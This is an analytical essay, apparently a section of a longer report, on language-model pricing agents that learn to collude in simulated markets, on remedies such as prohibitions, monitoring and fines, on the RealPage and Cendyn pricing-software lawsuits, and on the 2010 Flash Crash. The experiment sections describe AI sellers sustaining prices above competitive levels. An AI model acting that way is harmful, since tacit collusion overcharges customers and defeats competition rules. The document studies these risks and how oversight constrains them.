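In most of these experiments, every seller used the same language model, but real competitors will often buy their software from different companies. At German petrol stations with one or two local rivals, margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software. If language-model sellers need matching software to keep prices high, customers would have some protection in markets where sellers use different software.

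### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in the logit market with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each agent's prompt stated a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each row of the table is an average of ten runs.

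| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one less than half its size | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% |

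Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of patience with the usual repeated-game threshold, which both sellers have to meet. A seller with a discount factor of 0 cannot meet it, so the theory predicts that prices will fall to 1.47, but they averaged 1.62.

The remaining increase may not depend on threats. In one run described by Keppo and colleagues, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The short-sighted seller's best response to 1.65 is 1.55, but charging 1.60 lowers its profit by only about 1 percent. The patient seller earns about 0.26, compared with 0.223 under ordinary competition. Like the slow retailer in Brown and MacKay's model, it gains by keeping its price high, provided its rival also raises its price part of the way.

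For unequal data, the theory depends on ρ, the probability that a seller notices its rival's price cut. Undercutting the monopoly price gains a seller 0.075 once. If the rival notices, it costs the seller 0.114 in every later round. With these profits, the condition for keeping to the high price is

δ ≥ 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.114ρ)

The threshold discount factor is 0.40 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.57 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 should keep the high price even if its rival would notice only one cut in 25.

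The agent without price data could still have noticed a price cut. Demand had no random element, so if the agent's sales fell while its own price stayed the same, its rival must have cut. In the run described in detail, the agent did not make this inference. It settled on 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tested higher prices, and the rival then moved to 1.55 to win more customers. A more capable model might make the inference, so a lack of price data may not give lasting protection against collusion.

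The Q-learning results provide little evidence about the long run. Keppo and colleagues trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner, then paired it with a language model for at most 1,000 periods, or six weeks of hourly repricing. They suggest that Q-learners cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation, but a simpler explanation is that Q-learners need far longer to adapt to a new partner. These pairs never settled, so the table gives the lower of the two prices in the final period, which understates the average.

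Keppo and colleagues also ran five repetitions per condition with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.93. Unequal patience lowered the average to 2.00, and unequal data to 2.09. The profit gain Δ is only about 0.14 at a price of 2.31 but 0.96 at 2.00, so unequal patience brought the sellers' joint profit much closer to that of a successful cartel even though it lowered prices.

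### Adding more sellers

Keppo and colleagues report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level in markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They calculated all three percentages from the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The table shows the percentages recalculated with the competitive price for each number of sellers.

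| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Four sellers took 542 periods to converge on similar prices, compared with 195 for two sellers. Their price was 42 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Five sellers never met the test for stable prices, and their figure is again the lowest price in the final period. Prices fell when a fourth and fifth seller were added, but by less than the original percentages suggest.

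Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues either. In their market with identical products, three agents with the same set-up averaged a price of 0.26 over the last 100 periods, while four held the maximum price of 0.36. Each result comes from a single run.

### Four models from four companies

Lee tested variety more directly, by changing which models ran the four sellers in a market. The models were the cheapest from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. All sellers had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit and could see every seller's prices. Lee tested 11 market compositions, running each 20 times for 200 periods: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models.

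| Model | Average opening price, all markets | Final price, single-model market | Profit gain Δ, single-model market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 |

In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. According to Lee, the sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices. On average, the sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and customers were worse off than under a monopoly.

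Everyone in that market would have preferred ordinary competition, but the sellers' prices were not an equilibrium. If all four charge 3.00, each earns 0.034 per period, while a single seller that cut its price to 1.79 would earn 0.54. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened. The agents wrote in their notes that this was a stable equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, which was badly wrong. These cases fail the best-response test, so they are better evidence of poor pricing than of structural risk.

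### What mixing the models changed

Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prices followed a different pattern. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Price when mixed | Single-model average | Δ when mixed | Single-model average |
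|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The average price was lower in every mixed market, although only slightly for Gemini and Claude. Much of the drop came from markets with GPT, whose sellers overpriced most when they had only each other's prices to follow. Lee tested differences in profit rather than price, so it is unclear how many of the price differences could be due to chance. The clearest result came from the market with all four models, where half the runs ended near the competitive price.

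The effect of mixing models on prices depends on which model is added. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82. Lee traces this to the first 30 periods. Gemini opens at 3.00 and cuts its price quickly, but both Gemini and Claude almost stop changing their prices after about period 30. Prices in a market with two Gemini sellers therefore tend to settle at a higher level. In a market with Claude and DeepSeek, prices start lower, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts bring them down further before Claude stops responding.

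GPT had the largest effect on stability. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing in most markets, because they kept adjusting towards their rivals' prices and the rivals kept reacting.

### The leader's smaller share

Gemini did the most to raise prices, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with either. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller earns about 0.167 per period and each DeepSeek seller about 0.197. DeepSeek's slightly lower price lets it sell more while still benefiting from Gemini's high price.

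This could continue because Gemini usually did not punish undercutting. After period 30, it lowered its price in the period after a new undercut only 22 percent of the time. Tolerating undercutting made some sense, since Gemini's profit of 0.167 was still about twice the competitive profit of 0.08. Lee compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which the leader bears the cost of a high price and its followers make more of the sales. An investigator looking for the firm that raised prices would therefore find one that gained less than its followers.

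The leader sometimes earns more. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger DeepSeek model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented. The larger model then settled at 1.75, just below the smaller model's 1.80, and earned more. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, an agent with a summarised price history took 86 percent of the profit against a Gemini agent with the full history. When they repeated the pairing with GPT-5.6 Terra and moderate reasoning, the agent with the full history took 96 percent.

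### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, while Lee finds that differences alone do not reduce it. Their main figures, a 22 percent price rise and a Δ of 0.22, are different quantities and cannot be compared directly. Prices from both studies can be compared on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. With four identical sellers, the price is at 0.42 for DeepSeek in Keppo and colleagues' markets, and at 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Claude in Lee's. The choice of model therefore affects prices even when the number of sellers is the same.

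Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the model fixed and took away one seller's patience or data, while Lee gave every seller a long-run goal and full price data and changed only the model. Keppo and colleagues' closest test to Lee's paired a large model with a small one, and prices stayed high. Together the results suggest that sellers can sustain high prices more easily when their models differ than when their goals or information differ.

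The remaining differences between the studies are harder to separate. Keppo and colleagues used reasoning models and stopped a run once prices were close together, while Lee limited reasoning and ran every market for 200 periods. Lee rejected early stopping because a pilot showed it would have missed later changes in some markets.

### Instructions, fines and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival, and the concern is that they could divide the market by taking over one product each. A score from 0 to 4 measures how far specialisation and market concentration exceed the competitive equilibrium.

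| 90 runs per condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% |
| Outside enforcement | 1.82 | 6% |

The prohibition covered collusion, market division and restricting output, but it also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. Under outside enforcement, a separate program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. In theory, a firm will stop colluding if the probability of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty is at least the gain from colluding. The threat alone was not enough, since 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one warning or penalty.

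Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. The mixed pairs scored about as high as the matching ones, which supports Lee's finding that different models can collude.

The success of enforcement is somewhat uncertain because the program penalised the same specialisation and concentration that the score measures. Its notices advised firms to spread their output across both products, which could improve their score without lowering prices. Specialisation can also reduce costs when each firm makes the product it can produce more cheaply.

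Written instructions not to collude had opposite effects in two experiments. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the prohibition raised the score of two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60. The model is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The instructions differed, and so did what the agents had to do to obey them. An agent that sets prices can show it isn't colluding by charging less, while a firm with a cost advantage in one product has a reason to specialise even if it isn't colluding.

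The low price is also a problem for the remedy. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 0.02 per period, less than a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep such an instruction in its prompt. A regulator would find it hard to check whether the firm had kept it.

Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller logit market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs for each. With the profit prompt and no intervention, the average price was 1.73. It was 1.58 when the agents were warned that the market was being monitored, and 1.51 when they faced penalties based on the expected damages from overcharging. The competitive price was 1.47. The agents did not know the penalty formula and saw only that their profits were lower after prices stayed high.

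The third remedy was a new seller that picked random prices centred on 1.47. The two language-model sellers then charged 1.33 on average, below the new competitive price of 1.38. Some of that fall comes from ordinary competition with an extra product. Penalties leave the number of sellers unchanged, but Garra's formula requires the regulator to know the competitive and monopoly prices. These are easy to calculate in a simulated market and much harder to establish in a real one.

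## Landlords and hotels that shared pricing software

In most of the experiments, each program worked for one seller and saw little more than market prices. Plaintiffs in two sets of American lawsuits, by contrast, accuse competitors of sending private data to one software company, which then recommended prices to all of them. Rico (2025) reported in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* that critics called the landlords' practice "algorithmic collusion" too. But if the accusations are true, people designed these systems to keep prices up, and the cases are closer to misuse than to structural risk.

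### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents, and by its own estimate it controls at least 80 percent of the American market for such programs. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which contains the government's amended complaint against RealPage and several large landlords, gives the most detailed account of how the software worked. The complaint's claims remain allegations because RealPage settled before trial.

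Landlords used two of RealPage's programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, for about 3 million apartments. Every night RealPage collected details of each lease, including its length, its status and the rent after discounts, along with the number of people who had visited or applied. The public can look up advertised rents but not these figures, and listings do not show renewal rents. RealPage's other products gave it confidential data on more than 16 million apartments, many in buildings that did not use its pricing software.

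The newer program worked in three stages:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models of supply and demand on millions of leases from many landlords.
2. Every night the program produced a recommended rent for each floor plan in a building. It recommended a change if the building was letting apartments faster or slower than forecast, or if competitors' rents had moved. To decide the size of the change, it used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent.
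3. Once the landlord had set the floor plan's rent, the program priced each apartment, allowing for such things as the view and how long it had stood empty.

The program also used competitors' leases to calculate a range of market rents. It never recommended a rent below the bottom of that range, but it could recommend one above the top. Suppose similar apartments nearby rent for between $1,800 and $2,200. A half-empty building that could fill up at $1,750 would get a recommendation of at least $1,800, while a full one might get $2,250. If all the buildings nearby followed the software, the bottom of the range would fall mainly when somebody overrode a recommendation. RealPage wrote this rule into the software, so it keeps prices up without any program learning to punish a rival.

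Another feature staggered lease end dates so that a landlord would not have too many empty apartments at once. It could raise the price of a lease that ended at a bad time but never lowered the price of one that ended at a good time. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, it also factored in when competitors' leases would end. Even a landlord that rejected every recommended rent would still have had prices influenced by its rivals' private data.

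### How often landlords followed the recommendations

A property manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a business reason each time. If RealPage's pricing adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's superior. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically within limits, set by default at 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week.

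Even so, between 2017 and mid-2023 landlords set rents for new leases within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time. Nearly 60 percent of rents were within 2.5 percent, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. The Justice Department treats the wider bands as evidence of influence, but the 5 percent band is weak evidence because it can include rents set by managers who ignored the software. If the software recommends raising a rent from $2,000 to $2,060 and the manager leaves it at $2,000, the rent is still within 3 percent of the recommendation.

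### The government's case and RealPage's defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. High prices alone do not violate it, so the government had to identify an agreement. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds: agreements between RealPage and the landlords to share and use confidential data, and agreements between each landlord and RealPage to use software that both knew would align competitors' rents. The government also accused RealPage of using its store of data to monopolise the market for this software.

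Much of the evidence consists of what people said. A RealPage vice president said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that kept the industry down. One landlord, discussing another RealPage product, wrote that using subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

Landlords also contacted each other directly. In September 2020 the director of revenue management at Camden, a large landlord, asked a counterpart at Greystar about rent increases on renewals. The counterpart described Greystar's recent increases, its pricing plans for the next quarter and how it handled YieldStar's recommendations. Such exchanges took place before the software existed, and automation seems to have made them faster and more precise. A senior director at Cushman & Wakefield admitted in 2023 that collecting competitors' figures had been common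 in the industry "for a long time".

RealPage argues that landlords decide for themselves. In a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the company says its software helps them make "informed, independent decisions" and calls itself part of the solution to housing costs. The acceptance figures partly support this defence, since landlords departed from the recommended rent by more than 1 percent at least half the time. But the defence does not address the complaint about data, because a landlord can decide independently and still use a rival's confidential figures to do so.

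The effect on rents is uncertain. RealPage told prospective clients that access to competitors' data would help them outperform those competitors by 2 to 7 percent, but this was a sales claim, and the landlords in a city can't all outperform one another. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that price coordination through such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month. That estimate comes from an economic model rather than a direct comparison of rents before and after landlords adopted the software.

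### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It involved no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The main terms apply to the software:

- When it recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information.
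- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- If rents can go above the top of the market range, they must be able to go below the bottom by the same percentage.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

The settlement makes narrow exceptions for buildings with too little history of their own. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the settlement lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four. In the spring of 2026, the government still defended the terms, telling the court that they fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Some landlords settled separately. A judge approved Greystar's settlement with the Justice Department in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026,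 *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

This kind of remedy is possible because one company ran the system. RealPage could have prevented much of the alleged harm by keeping each landlord's data separate, so the case falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk. Under the settlement, every large landlord in a city could still use the same program with public data. The simulated sellers needed only their rivals' public prices to learn to collude.

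### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from one company, Cendyn. Guests in both cities sued, and federal appeals courts reached opposite results.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn | A price-fixing agreement among the hotels |
| Did guests allege that Cendyn pooled hotels' private data? | No | Yes |
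| Share of recommendations accepted, as alleged | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case may proceed |

The guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (9th Cir. 2025), the Las Vegas case, first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow Cendyn's prices. On appeal they dropped that claim and argued that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised room prices. The judges replied that a licence requires a hotel to pay for the software but does not limit how the hotel competes. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for a later check-out, but they still compete for each other's customers.

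The Las Vegas hotels gave Cendyn private data, but the guests never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's data to price another's rooms. The judges noted that their analysis might have been different if confidential information had been shared among the hotels.

The Atlantic City hotel guests alleged that Cendyn's software combined the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures as they changed, that every hotel knew this, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its recommendations. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed a lower court's dismissal of the case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026).

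The guests had no direct proof of an agreement, so they had to show that the hotels behaved alike and that something more than independent choice explained it. Evidence of the second can include behaviour that makes sense only if rivals cooperate. The guests alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. They argued that a casino-hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its prices, because its guests also gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

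That goes further than the figures justify. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over the same three years, which accounts for more than half of the increase. A hotel may also have decided that it could earn more by selling fewer rooms at higher prices. The Las Vegas guests had described this change of strategy, and the Ninth Circuit judges answered that seeking profit instead of full rooms does not harm competition. The pooled data are stronger evidence, because a hotel that lets rivals benefit from data on its current prices and vacancies makes itself easier to undercut. It has little reason to do this unless it expects them not to undercut it.

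The Atlantic City ruling is the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents it as a break with the Ninth Circuit's Las Vegas ruling. The two courts disagree less than their opposite results suggest, because the Las Vegas guests had given up the claim on which the Atlantic City guests won. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive only if competitors pooled private data.

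Both cases concern the same products, so the difference may lie in what the guests' lawyers alleged rather than in how the software worked. The Third Circuit judges expressly made no finding on that point and decided only that the allegations, if true, make an agreement plausible. The guests still have to prove them.

### Why independent programs escape

Lawyers call the arrangement alleged in Atlantic City a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Cendyn is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without that agreement, there is no price-fixing among competitors. The Third Circuit judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, to explain why software does not excuse the hotels. Under her test, if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all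 what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

The Q-learning sellers in the simulated duopoly had no shared intermediary, because each learned on its own from public prices. The Ninth Circuit restated the rule that applies to such sellers, which is that companies may legally watch competitors and price accordingly, even when everyone's prices rise as a result. The Third Circuit accepted that high prices in a market with few sellers may reflect only tacit collusion, which American courts treat as lawful unless there is evidence of an agreement.

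The legal distinction therefore roughly matches the distinction between misuse and structural risk. Prosecutors and customers can win only cases in which someone arranged the outcome, so those cases are poor examples of harm without a culprit. Cases in which nobody arranged the outcome are better examples, but they rarely reach court.

### How far newer rules close the gap

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. This definition could include public data, so it is broader than the one in the RealPage settlement. But the law prohibits using such a method only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier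 to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The ban on agreements would still not cover two firms whose own programs learned to keep prices high, because the firms would have made no agreement.

New York's law covers only rental housing, not hotels, petrol stations or online shops, but it weakens the requirement of an agreement. It covers software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly uses these recommendations to set rents is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even if it never spoke to a competitor. This would apply to a landlord that merely bought the product, knowing how it worked.

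Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits one or more dominant firms from abusing their position, even if they have no agreement with each other. The EU's courts have accepted that several firms can be dominant together because they coordinate tacitly. But holding such a position is legal, so the European Commission would have to prove an abuse. Its draft guidelines of August 2024 on Article 102 deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, whereas colluding sellers overcharge customers. Article 102 also prohibits unfairly high prices, but to prove a violation the Commission would need to show what a fair price would have been.

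## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. CNNMoney (2010) estimated that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. No news about the economy or the companies explains such a sudden fall and recovery. Thousands of traders took part in the collapse, and no common designer had arranged it. Many were running their own programs, whereas the competitors in the cases against RealPage and Cendyn shared one company's software.

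Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash. Their staffs' findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), are the official account, which researchers and traders have disputed ever since.

### The market where the fall began

The official account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A futures contract sets the price now for a trade at a later date. When an E-mini expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares, at $50 per index point. With the index at 1,100, one contract represents $55,000 of shares, and the buyer pays the seller $50 for each point the index falls. A fund that owns shares can therefore sell E-minis to hedge, or protect itself, against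 a falling market.

CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, matches buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Prices move in steps of a quarter of a point. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analysed the market's transaction records and found that about 500 contracts were typically waiting at the best price on each side in early May 2010.

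If there are buy orders for 500 contracts at each price step, an order to sell 1,000 at once uses up two steps and lowers the price by half a point, or about 0.05 percent. If there are buy orders for only 20 contracts at each step, the same sell order uses up 50 steps and lowers the price by 12.5 points, or more than 1 percent. The first market has more liquidity, meaning traders can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much.

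Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment. A market maker buys from people who want to sell now and sells a little later to people who want to buy, earning a small margin. No firm was required to make a market in the E-mini. Many of the firms that acted as intermediaries were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often, in fractions of a second, and never hold much for long.

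### From 2:32 to 3:08

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The official report does not name the company, Waddell & Reed, but its identity soon became public. Each minute, the program was to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

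The company had made a sale of at least this size once in the previous 12 months. That time, it combined manual trading with several programs that accounted for price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

This time high-frequency traders, longer-term buyers and others absorbed the first sales. The price then fell as follows, according to Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, an early draft of the same study:

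| Eastern time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The selling program starts |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Selling continues with few buyers left |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | CME's computers halt trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 2:45:38 | about the same | A rapid rise begins |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

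In those first 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard halted trading because the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 points, above the limit of 6. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its earlier level.

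Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has fallen to a chosen level. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point, a share of Apple sold for almost $100,000.

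### How a volume target feeds on itself

A program with a target of 9 percent of volume slows down when few people are trading. But volume includes trades in which dealers pass the same contracts back and forth, so it can rise without any new buyers who intend to keep the contracts.

Suppose other people trade 9,100 contracts a minute and the program sells 900, for a total of 10,000. If the buyers keep those 900 contracts, the total stays at 10,000 and the program goes on selling 900 a minute. If instead each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute, the 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume. The total rises to 18,100, and the program sells 9 percent of that, or 1,629 contracts, in the next minute.

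| Minute | Contracts sold if each trades once | Contracts sold if each trades ten times | Total market volume in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 18,100 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,629 | 25,390 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,285 | 31,951 |
| 4 | 900 | 2,876 | 37,856 |
| 5 | 900 | 3,407 | 43,170 |

After five minutes the program has sold about 11,100 contracts instead of 4,500, although no new buyers want to hold them. If each contract changes hands k times, volume approaches 9,100/(1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute. With k = 10, that is 91,000, of which the program sells 8,190. If k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts.

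The actual sale was fast. Over the previous three days the market had traded about 2.4 million contracts a day, or 5,900 a minute. At that pace, a program targeting 9 percent of volume would have taken well over two hours to sell 75,000 contracts. The program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, which implies a total volume of about 30,000 a minute if it kept to its target.

It is less clear how much of that volume came from recycled contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues' early draft describes a "hot potato" effect, in which high-frequency traders rapidly traded contracts with one another. They traded 1,455,000 contracts that day but rarely held more than 3,000. Albert Kyle, a co-author, said in the slides for *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this extra volume sped up the fund's sale and so probably increased its temporary effect on the price. Yet high-frequency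 traders' share of the day's volume fell to 29 percent from 34 percent over the previous three days, so other traders' volume had grown even faster.

### Was the fund's sale to blame?

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. Even while the program was running, they made up less than 9 percent of the volume. The company added that its markets had "functioned properly".

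Total volume is a poor yardstick because, as the hot-potato example shows, it doesn't measure how many contracts other traders were willing to keep. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* measures orders relative to each market's own pace of business. By that standard, the seemingly small selling imbalances in five market disruptions, including the one in 2010, were outliers large enough to have caused the disruptions.

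The data company Nanex blamed high-frequency traders for the fall, according to Financial Planning's October 2010 article *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Nanex pointed to a sale of $125 million of E-minis at 2:42, followed almost at once by sales of more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stock. Its founder, Eric Scott Hunsader, also disputed the regulators' statement that the selling program had no price limit, according to The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May*.

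Nanex argued that the fund only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, and never sent marketable orders, which accept a buyer's existing offer and can push the price down. But the finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's trading data and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price. The other half were limit orders, which set a minimum price.

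The same data also complicate the official account. Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013) quotes an earlier paper by Menkveld, which found that the fund did not follow its volume target blindly and sold more when the price briefly rose. Its trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the halt. But about 300 milliseconds after its trades, others sold heavily and the price dropped sharply. Menkveld suggested that the crash was "the product of agent interaction" and not caused by any single agent.

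That delay is far too short for a person to react, so other programs were probably responding to the fund's sales or to the same signals. The fund could still have started the fall, even if other trades caused most of it.

### High-frequency traders kept to their usual rules

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 percent of American retail investment advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues tested that belief using records identifying the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade.

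The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts relative to their volume. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers. They used trading on 3 to 5 May to choose both groups, so an account could not drop out of a group because it behaved differently in the crash.

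The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. During the fall, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Most of the difference went to a mixed group of traders that included arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling shares or funds in the stock market.

To test whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour, the researchers compared the change in each group's holdings each second with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. The Market Makers' pattern changed during the fall, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern was statistically almost indistinguishable from that of the three days before. The test covered only about 13 minutes of falling prices, so it could have missed a modest change in the High Frequency Traders' behaviour.

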